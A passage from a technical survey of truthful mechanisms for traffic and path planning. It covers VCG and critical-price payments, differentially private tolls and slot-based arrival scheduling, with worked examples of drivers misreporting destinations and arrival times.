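Cᵢ(A*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ(A*) − (an amount that does not depend on her report).

If a driver tells the truth, the planner picks the assignment in S that minimizes the sum of the first two terms. If she lies, the planner still picks an assignment from S, so that sum can't be smaller and she gains nothing by lying.

The proof works because the list stays the same whatever the driver reports, and because she bears the cost of an assignment on the list.

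A longer list contains better assignments but takes longer to search, as *Single Parameter Combinatorial Auctions with Partially Public Valuations* (2010) points out. Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions of several goods, a truthful rule with VCG-type payments must be maximal-in-range, except possibly where two outcomes tie. Unless such a rule is fully optimal, it will sometimes withhold a good from the only bidder who wants it. If the list lacks some division of the goods, and each bidder wants exactly her part of that division, someone goes without a good that nobody else wants. For example, if a planner's list never has Max on the bridge and Nora in the tunnel together, the planner will leave a crossing empty on a day when they are the only drivers and those are the only crossings they want.

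### Three mechanisms for path finding

Friedrich and colleagues applied this idea to agents such as drones, which move through a grid one step at a time and must not collide. Each agent has a private value for arriving and a private cost per time step, whether it moves or waits. The planner maximises total welfare, the value of the arrivals minus the cost of the time spent.

The first mechanism, *payment-CBS*, finds the optimum by *conflict-based search*. The search starts with each agent on its shortest path. When two agents collide, it creates two cases, each of which bars one of them from that place at that moment, and replans the barred agent's path. It always continues with the most promising case. When the search ends, the planner charges ordinary VCG payments.

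The second, *exhaustive-PBS*, resolves each collision by deciding which of the two agents has priority. The usual version of this search follows one promising sequence of priority choices and stops at the first collision-free plan, so the agents' reports affect where it stops. Friedrich and colleagues instead search every sequence to the end and choose the best resulting plan. The set of plans depends only on the starts and goals, so the rule is maximal-in-range. But in the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of agents.

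The third, *Monte Carlo prioritised planning*, works with a sample:

1. Draw m priority orders at random, without looking at the reports.
2. Plan paths for each order, one agent at a time, as in serial dictatorship.
3. Keep the plan with the highest total welfare.
4. Charge each agent the difference between the most welfare that the others have in any of the m plans and what they have in the chosen one.

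Computing the payments requires no further planning. For the 1,100 drivers on the map of Rome, 100 orders would take 110,000 shortest-path searches, which would run in minutes. If an agent's path would cost more than arriving is worth to it, the agent stays at home, but the planner keeps the path reserved. If the planner released it, the other agents' paths would depend on that agent's reported value, and the list would no longer be fixed.

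### What the experiments show

Friedrich and colleagues tested the mechanisms on four standard benchmark maps, with 100 instances per setting and m = 100. The baseline was first come, first served, which they implemented as a single random order without payments.

| Map | Most agents | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| random-32-32-20 | 3,000 | 60 minutes |
| den312d | 1,000 | 60 minutes |
| den520d | 1,500 | 90 minutes |
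| Paris_1_256 | 1,500 | 90 minutes |

Payment-CBS achieved the highest welfare on the instances it finished, but it and exhaustive-PBS ran out of time on the larger ones. The sampling mechanism handled far more agents and had higher welfare than the baseline. On two maps extended to three dimensions by stacking five copies, the sampling mechanism solved every instance within an hour, including some with thousands of agents.

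The size of the gain is harder to judge. Friedrich and colleagues note that they could increase it at will by drawing values and costs from more spread-out distributions. On the three-dimensional map of Paris, even the optimum was barely better than first come, first served, because the agents had plenty of room to avoid one another. A sample of 100 covers only a tiny part of the possible orders. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and with many agents the total probably varies little between orders. Friedrich and colleagues suggest using public knowledge to improve the sample, for instance by including only orders that put agents with known high costs near the front.

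With 1,810 agents on the smallest map, most payments were zero or very small. An agent pays only if leaving its welfare out of the sum changes which of the 100 plans comes out best, and one agent in 1,810 rarely changes the result. If the sample had only one order, nobody would pay, however long the delays. The payment formula therefore explains the small payments better than Friedrich and colleagues' interpretation that the agents impose little cost on one another, which seems unlikely on a grid of 1,024 cells.

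### What a false destination changes

Friedrich and colleagues assume that agents truthfully report their starts and goals, because a path to the wrong place would be worthless to them. The guarantee therefore covers only private values and time costs. The assumption is reasonable for drones that must fly the path they are given, but less so for the drivers that Serafino and colleagues study, who can leave their routes.

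Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara start from the depot on a network of one-way roads. The bridge leads to the square and costs 1. The tunnel leads to Cara's home and costs 4, and a road from there to the square costs another 4. The bridge and the tunnel each have room for one car. Roads from the square cost 2 to Ann's home and 1 to Ben's. The ring roads cost 9 to Ann's home, 6 to Ben's and 9 to Cara's. The planner has drawn two orders and uses the sampling mechanism with costs in place of welfare.

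| Ann's report | Order | Ann's cost | Ben's cost | Cara's cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home | Ann, Ben, Cara | 3 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| Home | Ben, Ann, Cara | 9 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Square | Ann, Ben, Cara | 1 | 6 | 4 | 11 |
| Square | Ben, Ann, Cara | 8 | 2 | 9 | 19 |

If Ann tells the truth, the planner uses the first order. Ben and Cara then have a combined cost of 10, compared with 6 in the second order, so Ann pays the difference of 4. Adding her travel cost of 3 brings her total to 7. If she falsely names the square, the planner still uses the first order. But in the second order she would now take the tunnel, which would push Cara onto her ring road and raise Ben and Cara's combined cost to 11. The first order is now the best one for them, so Ann pays nothing. She crosses the bridge and drives home at a total cost of 3.

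The planner could prevent this by replanning every sampled order without Ann, so that her report could not affect the comparison. She would then pay 4 whichever destination she reported. Doing this for every driver multiplies the computation by roughly the number of drivers, and a false destination can still change the list itself.

Suppose Hal and Ida each want to drive three-quarters of the way round the one-way ring. Besides the cross streets of length 10, a roomy bypass can take either of them anywhere at a cost of 30. Whoever goes first takes the ring at a cost of 3 and forces the other onto the bypass, so the total cost is 33 in either order. If the planner breaks the tie by putting Hal first, Hal pays 27, which brings his total cost to 30.

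Now Hal names R, halfway round the ring, as his destination. Both orders have a reported total of 13, and the planner again uses Hal's. It sends him along two ring roads and sends Ida by one ring road and one cross street, which costs her 11. Hal can then reach his real destination by a similar route, also at a cost of 11. His payment is 8, the difference between Ida's 11 and the 3 her trip would cost if she drove alone, so his total is 19 instead of 30. The two real trips cost 22, the lowest possible total, which no assignment on the list achieved when he told the truth. If ties went to Ida's order, she could do the same by naming P.

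First come, first served avoids both problems. With a single order and no payments, it is truthful about destinations as well.

### Critical prices

Some rules that are not maximal-in-range can still be truthful with a different kind of payment. This works when the rule decides only whether to serve each request and is *monotone*, meaning that a driver who gets a place would still get it if she reported a higher value. With the other drivers' reports fixed, she gets a place if she reports a value above some threshold, called the *critical price*, and not if she reports one below it. The planner charges each driver it serves her critical price and charges nothing to drivers it does not serve.

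Telling the truth is then a dominant strategy. If a driver's true value is above the threshold, she gets the place at a price she cannot change. If it is below, she could get the place only by paying more than it is worth to her.

Ranking Lena, Max and Nora by their savings per crossing is monotone. Max keeps his crossing as long as his reported saving is above Lena's 9.5 per crossing, so he pays 9.5 and gains 0.5. Nora pays nothing, because Max already blocks Lena. If Lena claimed to save 21, she would pay 20 for crossings that save her 19. The total saving is still 1 below the best possible, but no driver can gain by exaggerating.

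Azar, Gamzu and Gutner (2007), in *Truthful Unsplittable Flow for Large Capacity Networks*, use critical prices on networks. Each request has a publicly known origin and destination, a private value and a private demand, which is the amount of capacity it needs. The planner decides which requests to serve and by which routes, and wants to serve as much value as possible. Their method gives each road an internal price, which starts at 1 divided by its capacity, and repeats these steps:

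1. Find the cheapest route for each waiting request at the current internal prices.
2. Serve the request with the lowest route price multiplied by its demand and divided by its value.
3. Raise the internal prices of the roads on that route exponentially.

The algorithm stops when every request has a route or when the sum of each road's price times its capacity passes a limit. The limit is set so that no road is ever overfull.

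The method is monotone. If it selects a request in the tenth round, raising that request's value or lowering its demand either gets it selected earlier or leaves the first nine rounds unchanged. In the second case, the request's score in the tenth round is at least as good as before, so the method selects it again.

The value served is close to 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the maximum, so the ratio of the maximum to the value served is close to e/(e − 1), or about 1.58. The previous best truthful method without randomness had a ratio near 2.72. Azar and colleagues show that no method that picks routes one at a time by a similar score can improve on 1.58 on one-way networks.

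The guarantee requires every road to have a capacity at least on the order of ln m, where m is the number of roads and the largest demand is 1. For the 8,870 roads on the map of Rome, ln m is only about 9, but the constants in the proof are large. Every road needs room for about 330 drivers even for a ratio of 3.2, and for about 33,000 for a ratio within 10% of 1.58. The average road in Serafino and colleagues' version of the map had room for 27. When some road has room for only one request of the largest size, Azar and colleagues cite a result that no fast method can guarantee a ratio much below the square root of the number of junctions unless P = NP, even if everyone is honest.

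This problem also differs from route assignment because a driver cares only whether she gets a route, not how long it is, and the planner may turn her away. In route assignment, everyone travels, and a driver's destination determines her cost for every possible route, so her report can't be reduced to a single value. *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* proves that even when a bidder is interested in just two different bundles of goods, there may be no payments that make the paper's ranking method truthful.

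In *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem*, Anand, Ali and Banerjee (2026) propose critical prices for path finding when only the cost per step is private. Their planner lists the collision-free plans that pass certain fairness tests, picks the one with the highest total welfare and charges each agent a critical cost multiplied by the number of steps in its path. They state that truth-telling is a dominant strategy but do not prove it. One of the tests rejects any plan in which two agents' welfare differs by more than a set amount, and the planner calculates welfare from the reported costs. An agent with an unusually good path could therefore report a higher cost so that the plan passes the test, which means the proof for maximal-in-range rules does not apply.

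## Tolls computed from reported destinations

VCG payments and critical prices require a planner who can charge each driver an individual amount. Many cities can only charge every driver on a road the same toll. Suppose the planner also can't force anyone onto a route, and that roads slow down as traffic grows instead of filling up at a fixed limit. The planner can still ask drivers about their trips, suggest routes and set tolls.

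Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2015) designed a scheme for this planner in *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators*. If the other drivers are honest and follow their suggestions, a driver can gain at most a limited amount by doing otherwise, and this amount becomes negligible relative to the longest delays as the number of drivers grows. This guarantee is weaker than making truth-telling a dominant strategy.

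### Marginal-cost tolls

Write ℓₑ(y) for the delay on road e when y drivers use it. A driver's cost is the sum of the delays and tolls on her route. Everyone values time equally, so tolls can be measured in minutes. The *marginal-cost toll* on a road with y drivers is

τₑ(y) = (y − 1) · (ℓₑ(y) − ℓₑ(y − 1)),

which is the delay that one driver causes the other y − 1.

Suppose ten drivers are going from a depot to a square. The old road takes y minutes when y drivers use it, and the ring road always takes 10. Without tolls, nine or ten drivers end up on the old road, and the ten trips take 91 or 100 minutes in total. The lowest possible total is 75, with five drivers on each road. The toll on the old road is then 4 × (5 − 4) = 4, so each driver there has a travel time plus toll of 5 + 4 = 9. For a driver who switched from the ring road to the old road, the sum would be 6 + 4 = 10, the same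 as on the ring road.

This works on any network because a driver's delay and toll on a road add up to

ℓₑ(y) + τₑ(y) = y · ℓₑ(y) − (y − 1) · ℓₑ(y − 1),

which is exactly what her presence adds to the total delay there. If the toll adjusts to the traffic, a driver who changes her route changes her own cost by the same amount as the total delay of all drivers. When that total is at its minimum, nobody can gain by switching.

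Tolls that vary with current traffic are hard to charge, so the planner fixes each toll at its value for the best traffic pattern. A fixed toll may allow several stable patterns. With a toll of 4, a pattern with six drivers on the old road is also stable, for a total of 76 minutes. Rogers and colleagues therefore have the planner also suggest a route to each driver.

### Two ways to gain from a false report

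The right tolls depend on where everyone is going, so a driver can change them by misreporting her destination. Suppose crossing a bridge takes no time with up to 1,000 cars on it, and each further car delays everyone on it by one second. If 1,001 drivers need to cross the river and the detour takes 2,000 seconds, the planner sends them all over the bridge at a toll worth 1,000 seconds. If one of them instead reports a destination on her own side of the river, the planner counts only 1,000 cars and sets the toll at zero. She crosses anyway, and her delay and toll together fall from the equivalent of 1,001 seconds to 1 second.

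A false report can also change the routes that the planner suggests to others. Suppose the planner sends Ann, one of the ten drivers going to the square, round the ring road at a cost of 10. If she instead reports a shop near the end of the old road that is hard to reach from the ring road, the planner puts her on the old road and sends someone else round the ring road to keep five drivers on each. The toll is still 4, and Ann drives past the shop to the square at a cost of 9. She could not have saved that minute by telling the truth and then ignoring the suggestion.

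### Limiting each driver's influence

Game theorists call a planner a *weak mediator* if drivers may refuse to report, report a false trip, or use the planner's suggestion however they like. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of traffic apps, whose users can ignore the app or try to mislead it into giving them better routes. The paper contrasts this with a *strong mediator*, who can verify the report of anyone who takes part.

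Both of the lies above work because a single report changes the tolls or the other drivers' routes. *Differential privacy*, a standard for protecting personal data, limits this kind of influence by requiring a program to produce almost the same distribution of results whatever any one person's data are. A program that suggests routes can't meet this standard, because Ann's route must end at the destination she reports. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) therefore introduced *joint differential privacy*, which limits Ann's influence only on what everyone else receives.

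Let Dᵢ be the trip that driver i reports, and M₋ᵢ(D) the tolls together with the routes suggested to all the other drivers. The planner's method M is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private if, for every driver i, all reports D₋ᵢ by the others, every pair of reports Dᵢ and D′ᵢ, and every set B of possible outcomes,

P[M₋ᵢ(Dᵢ, D₋ᵢ) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · P[M₋ᵢ(D′ᵢ, D₋ᵢ) ∈ B] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if the planner would send 500 cars over the bridge with probability 20% after one report from Ann, a different report from her can raise that probability to at most 22.1%. A positive δ allows for rare exceptions.

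A planner can meet this condition by posting a public "billboard" that satisfies ordinary differential privacy and making each driver's route depend only on the billboard and her own report. Each driver then affects the others' routes only through the billboard, on which she has little influence. The billboard can be short. *Coordination Complexity* (Cummings, Ligett and colleagues, 2015) shows that about k log n bits are enough to match n people to k kinds of places almost optimally, if everyone follows the instructions. For a million drivers and 100 parking garages, that is about 2,000 bits, while a list of everyone's garage takes more than six million.

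### From reports to routes and tolls

Rogers and colleagues' planner collects the reports and then does the following on a computer, before anyone drives:

1. Find a nearly optimal traffic pattern, at first allowing each driver to be split among several routes. In each round, the planner looks for the road where its traffic target differs most from the drivers' current routes, choosing with some randomness, and puts a penalty on it. It then adjusts each driver's routes in response to the penalties, which serve as the billboard.
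2. Draw one whole route for each driver, with probabilities equal to her shares of the routes.
3. Count the drivers on each road, add random noise to the count, and compute the marginal-cost toll from the noisy count.
4. Find the drivers who could still save a lot at these tolls, and move each of them to the route that the noisy counts show to be best for her.
5. Post the tolls and send each driver her suggested route.

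Step 4 should affect few drivers. Under marginal-cost tolls, a driver who saves s minutes by switching routes also reduces the total delay by s minutes. If the pattern's total delay is A minutes above the minimum, at most roughly A/s drivers can save that much.

### Why honesty is nearly the best response

Let η be the most that a driver could save by leaving her suggested route when everyone is honest, and let H be the highest cost a trip could have, tolls included. Suppose the other drivers are honest and follow their suggestions, and compare Ann's honest trip with any lie:

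- If Ann is honest, her cost is at most η more than that of the best route given the tolls and the others' routes.
- If she lies, the tolls and the others' routes have almost the same distribution as before. The expected cost of the best route against them therefore differs by at most H(2ε + δ), for ε below 1.
- Whatever she does after lying, she can't do better than the best route against those tolls and routes.

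Ann can therefore gain at most

η + H(2ε + δ + β),

where β is the probability that the planner's method fails to find a good plan. Refusing to report counts as a lie here, so the bound covers that too.

Joint differential privacy alone would not be enough to make Ann report her destination truthfully. A planner who sends everyone bound for the square on a three-hour tour, whatever the others report, satisfies the condition, but Ann would then rather name the shop. Ordinary differential privacy also limits her influence on her own outcome, which makes telling the truth approximately a dominant strategy. Kearns and colleagues attribute this to a 2007 result by McSherry and Talwar.

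The bound on Ann's gain holds whatever trips the others really want to make, so she doesn't need to guess them. Economists call this an *ex-post equilibrium*. Unlike a dominant strategy, it allows a small gain and relies on the others being honest and following their suggestions. Suppose the planner suggests the old road to Ann, but the other nine drivers ignore their suggestions and all take it too. Ann's total is then 10 + 4 = 14, compared with only 10 on the ring road. Under a fixed order of priority, the truth is her best report even if everyone else lies.

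The tolls can leave drivers worse off. In the best pattern, the ten drivers lose 75 minutes and pay 20 in tolls, for a total of 95, compared with 91 or 100 without tolls. An equal split of VCG revenue gave Ann a reason to lie, but here the planner can compute an equal refund from the noisy counts and the tolls. No single report changes either much, so the refund increases the possible gain from lying by at most a constant factor.

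### How many drivers the guarantee needs

Rogers and colleagues assume that the delay on a road is at most n, the number of drivers, and that one more driver adds at most a constant. With m roads, and ignoring constants and logarithms, they prove that

- a driver can gain at most m^(3/2) · n^(4/5) by lying or leaving her route, and
- the average delay is at most m · n^(4/5) above the minimum.

The bounds on the gain and the delay both grow more slowly than n, so they become negligible next to a delay of order n. But the bound on the gain is smaller than n only with more than m^(15/2) drivers, and the bound on the delay only with more than m⁵. With 100 roads, these thresholds are 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁰ drivers, both more than the world's population of about 8 billion. Guaranteeing a gain of at most a tenth of n requires 100,000 times as many drivers. If a typical trip's delay is ten times n because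 it uses many slow roads, the thresholds for the bounds to be smaller than that delay are lower by the same factor of 100,000.

Part of the problem is the choice of ε. A smaller ε gives each driver less influence but requires more noise, which makes the plan worse. In Rogers and colleagues' formulas, the influence contributes m · n · ε to the gain, and the errors in the plan contribute m^(9/8) · n^(3/4) / ε^(1/4). They set ε to m^(1/2)/n^(1/5), which makes the influence term larger. Setting ε to m^(1/10)/n^(1/5) instead makes the terms equal, and both the gain and the extra delay are then at most of order m^(11/10) · n^(4/5). The table gives the number of drivers at which each bound falls below n.

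| Roads | Gain, published ε | Extra delay, published ε | Both, smaller ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3 × 10⁷ | 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ |
| 100 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| 8,870 (the map of Rome) | 4 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10²¹ |

Even with the better choice, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a real city. It does show that the problem gets easier as the population grows, whereas the worst-case losses of priority rules increase with the number of drivers.

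The actual losses may be much smaller than the bounds. *Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization for Network Routing Applications* (2022) tested a related method on the Sioux Falls network. The method learns routes from records of past trips while hiding each person's data. At realistic levels of traffic, total travel time was 2% above the best achievable. The simulation didn't include drivers who lie, so it is evidence of how much the noise increases travel time, but not of how much drivers could gain by lying.

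### Roads that slow down suddenly

The proof also needs a condition that Rogers and colleagues do not state. They say that a marginal-cost toll changes by at most a constant when one driver joins the road. This is true if delay grows linearly with the number of drivers, but not for every delay function they allow.

Suppose the same bridge now has 2,000 drivers and a detour of 500 seconds. The best plan sends 1,000 drivers each way, because one more car on the bridge would save its driver 499 seconds and delay the other 1,000 by a second each. At exactly 1,000 cars the marginal-cost toll is zero, so everyone on the detour wants to switch. If the noisy count is 1,010, the toll is 1,009, and everyone on the bridge wants to leave. A toll between 499 and 500 would work, but the formula gives such a toll only if the count falls in a tiny interval just above 1,000.

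Step 4 assumes that only a few drivers want to switch. If the numbers grow in proportion, the planner will eventually move half the population at once. With a toll of zero, everyone ends up on the bridge, and the average delay is four times the minimum. Smoothing the corner in the delay function, as the theorem requires, doesn't change this.

The proof works if the slope of the delay function changes by at most about 1/n with each additional car. Roads that stay fast until they are almost full violate this condition, and the fixed capacities that Serafino and colleagues assume are the extreme case.

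### Suggestions without tolls

*Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (Rogers and Roth, 2013) describes an earlier scheme without tolls, in which the planner, like a GPS device, can only suggest routes. The planner simulates drivers who switch to better routes one at a time and see only noisy counts of the traffic on each road. After a driver switches, many others have to move before she has much reason to switch again, so she changes the counts only a few times and a little noise can hide her influence. The simulation stops when nobody can gain much by switching, and the planner suggests the resulting routes.

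With n drivers and m roads, if delays are between 0 and 1 and each driver changes a road's delay by at most about 1/n, the gain from lying is at most of order L · (m/n)^(1/4), where L is the number of roads on the longest possible route. With 100 roads and L = 25, this falls below 1 at about 40 million drivers. That is far fewer than the toll scheme needs, but the planner only guides drivers to a pattern they could have settled into on their own. On the two roads to the square, that pattern puts nine or ten drivers on the old road, for a total of 91 or 100 minutes instead of the minimum of 75. Rogers and Roth recall that when delays grow linearly, such a pattern has at most 2.5 times the minimum total delay. For arbitrary convex delays, this ratio has no upper limit.

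*Mechanism Design in Large Games* had solved a more general problem, covering any game in which each player has little effect on the others, but only for a strong mediator. The mediator computes a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a player's suggestion may contain information about what the others were told to do. A driver who reports a false trip may therefore learn something useful from the different suggestion she receives. In Rogers and Roth's scheme, that information would help her little, because nobody could do much better even if she knew all the others' routes.

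*When Competition Helps* (2025) studies a routing game in which a single central mediator cannot bring about the best traffic pattern, but competing planners can.

### Posted prices on roads that fill up

Nobody seems to have improved Rogers and colleagues' bounds for general networks whose roads slow down with traffic. The closest later progress is for roads with hard capacity limits. *Near Optimal Jointly Private Packing Algorithms via Dual Multiplicative Weight Update* (Huang and Zhu, 2019) considers a planner who may turn drivers away and wants to maximise the total value of the trips that fit on the network. Each driver's trip has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on her route.

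Huang and Zhu's planner raises and lowers a price on each road, with noise, until demand fits the capacity. The total value is within αn of the maximum, as long as every road has room for about √m/(αε) drivers. For 100 roads with α and ε both 0.1, that is 1,000 drivers per road, compared with 10,000 for the previous method, again ignoring constants and logarithms. On the map of Rome, each road would have to hold about 9,400 drivers, but the average road there had room for 27. They also prove that no jointly private method can do much better.

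Their other method, random serial dictatorship with tolls, makes drivers honest without relying on privacy. The planner takes each driver once, in random order. Each driver gets the route she likes best at the current prices and pays those prices, and then the planner adjusts the prices with some noise. A driver's report affects only the prices for drivers who come after her, so telling the truth about both her destination and her values is exactly a dominant strategy. The tolls discourage early drivers from taking a place that a later driver needs much more. Two drivers may pay different amounts for the same road, depending on when their turns came.

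This method requires more capacity, with room for about √(mn)/(αε) drivers on each road. With a million drivers, 100 roads, α = 0.1 and weak privacy (ε = 1), every road needs room for 100,000 drivers, a tenth of the total.

### Tolls without reports

A planner can also avoid false reports by setting tolls without asking drivers for information, as in the daily toll adjustments of Jalota and colleagues. *Follower Agnostic Methods for Stackelberg Games* (2023) takes a similar approach on roads that slow down with traffic. The planner doesn't know anyone's trip and sees only how congested each road is after setting the tolls.

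Forecasts can replace some of this trial and error. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) designs rules from a predicted amount of traffic. If all drivers make the same trip, the best traffic pattern is an equilibrium when the prediction is exactly right, and the loss grows gradually with the prediction error, within a range the planner chooses. The paper shows that achieving both properties is not possible in general when drivers have different origins and destinations.

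## Reporting a preferred arrival time

Drivers compete for times as well as roads. Everyone who wants to cross a bridge at eight o'clock can get across eventually, but most people lose something by arriving an hour early or late. A planner who schedules the crossings therefore needs to know when each driver would like to arrive, and drivers may lie about that.

*Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) studies this problem on one road with a bottleneck that at most μ cars can pass per minute. In William Vickrey's classic 1969 model, drivers choose their own departure times and a queue forms. In this paper, the planner decides when each car passes, as it could on a lane reserved for automated vehicles, so there is no queue. A driver's only private information is her preferred arrival time. Her *schedule cost* depends only on how many minutes early or late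 she arrives, and it grows more than proportionally with that number.

Drivers do not report an exact time. They pick from a list of slots, as they would when booking a delivery:

1. The planner announces the slots, each Δ minutes wide.
2. Each driver names a slot.
3. The planner treats everyone who named a slot as if she wanted to arrive at its midpoint, and finds the schedule with the lowest total schedule cost.
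4. Drivers who named the same slot get places in random order within the stretch of time reserved for that slot.
5. Each driver passes at her assigned time and pays the toll for that time.

Suppose one car can cross per minute, and 120 drivers want to arrive at times spread evenly from 7:15 to 8:45. The crossings then take two hours, from 7:00 to 9:00. Arriving z minutes early or late costs a driver z² cents, so ten minutes costs 1 euro. If drivers report their preferred times in 15-minute slots, 20 drivers report each slot, and they need 20 minutes to cross.

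| Reported slot | Passing times | Average toll |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7:15–7:30 | 7:00–7:20 | €3.17 |
| 7:30–7:45 | 7:20–7:40 | €7.17 |
| 7:45–8:00 | 7:40–8:00 | €9.17 |

The slots after 8:00 mirror these.

### The order of passing and the price of a place

Drivers pass in the order of their reported times. Swapping two drivers who are out of order never raises the total cost, because each extra minute early or late costs more than the one before. Suppose the planner has places at 7:10 and 7:20 for one driver who wants 7:20 and another who wants 7:40. If they pass in the order of their preferred times, they arrive 10 and 20 minutes early, which costs 1 + 4 = 5 euros. In the reverse order, one is on time and the other is 30 minutes early, which costs 9 euros.

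The toll at any time is the *shadow price* of capacity, the amount by which the total schedule cost would fall if one more car could pass then. In the example, the toll at 8:00 is 9 euros. An extra place at 8:00 would let everyone who passes between 7:00 and 8:00 pass a minute later. The driver who passes at 7:00 is about 15 minutes early and would save about 30 cents, the one at 7:30 would save about 15 cents, and the savings of all sixty drivers add up to 9 euros. The toll is zero at 7:00 and 9:00. Like a marginal-cost toll, it charges each driver the cost that her place imposes on the others.

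Write c(s, t) for the schedule cost of passing at time t for a driver who wants the midpoint s of a slot, and p(t) for the toll. In the cheapest schedule, the sum

c(s, t) + p(t)

is the same at every time t in the stretch that belongs to the slot. As the minutes pass, the toll rises exactly as fast as this driver's schedule cost falls, so she doesn't care which place in the stretch she gets.

Other drivers who name the slot want a time up to Δ/2 from its midpoint. For them the two changes do not quite cancel, but the remainder per minute of passing time is at most proportional to Δ. Naming the next slot shifts a driver's passing time by an amount also proportional to Δ, so she can gain at most an amount of order Δ².

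### The same lie with and without a toll

Olga, one of the 120 drivers, wants to arrive at 7:24. The table gives her average cost in euros if she reports her true slot and if she reports the next one.

| Olga's report | Schedule cost | Toll | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7:15–7:30 (true) | 2.29 | 3.17 | 5.46 |
| 7:30–7:45 | 0.69 | 7.17 | 7.86 |

Without a toll the lie saves her 1.60 euros. With the toll it costs her 2.40.

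Without a toll, narrower slots do not remove the gain from lying. As the slots shrink to single moments, an honest Olga passes at 7:12, because the schedule spreads 90 minutes of preferred times over two hours. She is 12 minutes early, which costs her 1.44 euros. If she reports 7:33 instead, she passes at 7:24, exactly when she wants to. Sakai and Kawase prove that, without a toll, a driver's gain from lying stays above a positive constant however narrow the slots are, provided that her slot attracts more cars than can pass in Δ minutes and her preferred time is a fixed distance from the middle of the crossing period. This constant is half of what the driver's honest schedule costs her in the limit, so it is 72 cents for Olga. With the toll, a place at 7:24 costs 2.52 euros more than one at 7:12, which exceeds the 1.44 euros she would save.

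The planner already controls the passing times, so the toll is needed only to make drivers report truthfully, not to prevent a queue as on an ordinary road. It is large for that purpose. With exact reports, the drivers in the example would pay 6 euros each on average to support a schedule that costs them 75 cents each. Sakai and Kawase assume that the planner refunds the money in equal shares. In their model, this doesn't weaken the incentive to report truthfully, because no single driver can affect the size of the refund.

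### Two bounds that shrink with the square of the slot width

Their theorem on lying states that no driver can gain more than a constant times Δ², so halving the slots cuts the largest possible gain to about a quarter. It holds for all slots up to some maximum width, under three conditions:

- At the busiest moment, drivers want to arrive at a rate ν that is above μ but below 2μ.
- The curvature (second derivative) of the schedule cost does not vary too much. Its smallest value divided by its largest must exceed η + η², where η = 1 − μ/ν.
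- The number of drivers who want each time changes gradually over the period.

If the penalty for being late is twice the penalty for being equally early, the ratio in the curvature condition is 1/2, and ν has to stay below about 1.58μ.

In the example, a driver who wants 7:30 pays 7.50 euros on average in either slot, so she gains nothing by naming the neighbouring one. This contradicts Sakai and Kawase, who write that a driver near the edge of a slot can always gain this way. With squared costs that are the same for early and late arrivals, a driver on the edge gains only if the two slots have crossing stretches of different lengths. Her gain in cents is half the slot width times the difference, both in minutes. If one 15-minute slot needed 26 minutes of crossings and the next one 20, she would gain 7.5 × 6 = 45 cents by naming the less popular slot. Where demand changes smoothly, halving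 the slot width cuts the difference to a quarter and the gain to an eighth, a faster decrease than the theorem guarantees.

Their other theorem shows that if everyone names her true slot and the bottleneck is full throughout, the total schedule cost exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times NΔ², where N is the number of drivers. This holds for every slot width, without the conditions on the peak rate or the curvature. Drivers can be out of order only within a slot, where the shifts to earlier and later times cancel to a first approximation. In the example, 15-minute slots raise the average schedule cost from 75 cents to 1.25 euros, and slots half as wide raise it to about 88 cents.

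### How large the losses are

The main simulation has 720 vehicles and a bottleneck with a capacity of 1.5 vehicles per minute, so the crossings take eight hours. Preferred times are spread over six hours with a peak in the middle. Costs grow with the square of how early or late a vehicle is, and being an hour late costs 0.6 units, twice as much as being an hour early.

| Slot width | Extra schedule cost | Largest gain from lying, relative to a driver's average cost |
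| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 0.25% | under 0.1% |
| 15 minutes | 1.5% | under 1% |
| 30 minutes | 6.1% | not stated |

The average cost in the last column includes the toll. When Sakai and Kawase let drivers report whichever slot suited them best, fewer than 4% misreported, and the extra cost still fell to about a quarter of its previous value each time they halved the slots. Without the toll, their lower bound on the gain from misreporting rose from 0.033 to 1.2 units when they increased the number of drivers by half.

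The theorem on lying does not cover these results, because the peak rate in the simulation is 2.66 times the capacity. It does apply when preferred times are evenly spread, but its constant is too large to be useful in practice. For 15-minute slots, its upper bound on the gain from lying is 1 unit, which equals the penalty for being 77 minutes late. The gain in the main simulation was about 0.003 units. So the theorem establishes how fast the gain shrinks, but the evidence that the gain is small comes from the simulation.

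The percentages also depend on the length of the peak, because the model's results depend on the slot width relative to the period over which people want to arrive. If the same pattern of preferred arrival times were compressed into three hours, 15-minute slots would add 6.1% to the cost, as 30-minute slots do here. Many rush hours are shorter than six hours, so a city would probably need narrower slots than the table suggests.

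### Drivers too small to move the price

The theory assumes that each driver is too small a part of the traffic to affect the tolls. Economists call truthfulness under this assumption *strategyproofness in the large*, a term from Azevedo and Budish. In a real population, one driver's report does change the toll, by an amount roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of drivers. Sakai and Kawase found the effect negligible with 10 to 60 vehicles per slot. Rogers and colleagues used noise to limit each driver's influence and proved a bound for a finite number of drivers.

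A bigger limitation is that all drivers have the same schedule cost, which the planner knows. Suppose one driver wants to arrive at 8:00 but loses only a tenth as much as the others from being early. If she reports 7:45–8:00, her average total cost is 9.30 euros. If she reports 7:15–7:30, she passes about 50 minutes early and her total cost is 5.70 euros. The lie doesn't hurt the schedule much, and may even improve it by freeing a popular place, but the planner can no longer trust the reports. Sakai and Kawase leave drivers with different costs and roads with several bottlenecks in a row to future work. In their model, drivers can't choose a route and must pass when the planner tells them to.

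### Selling permits for a place and a time

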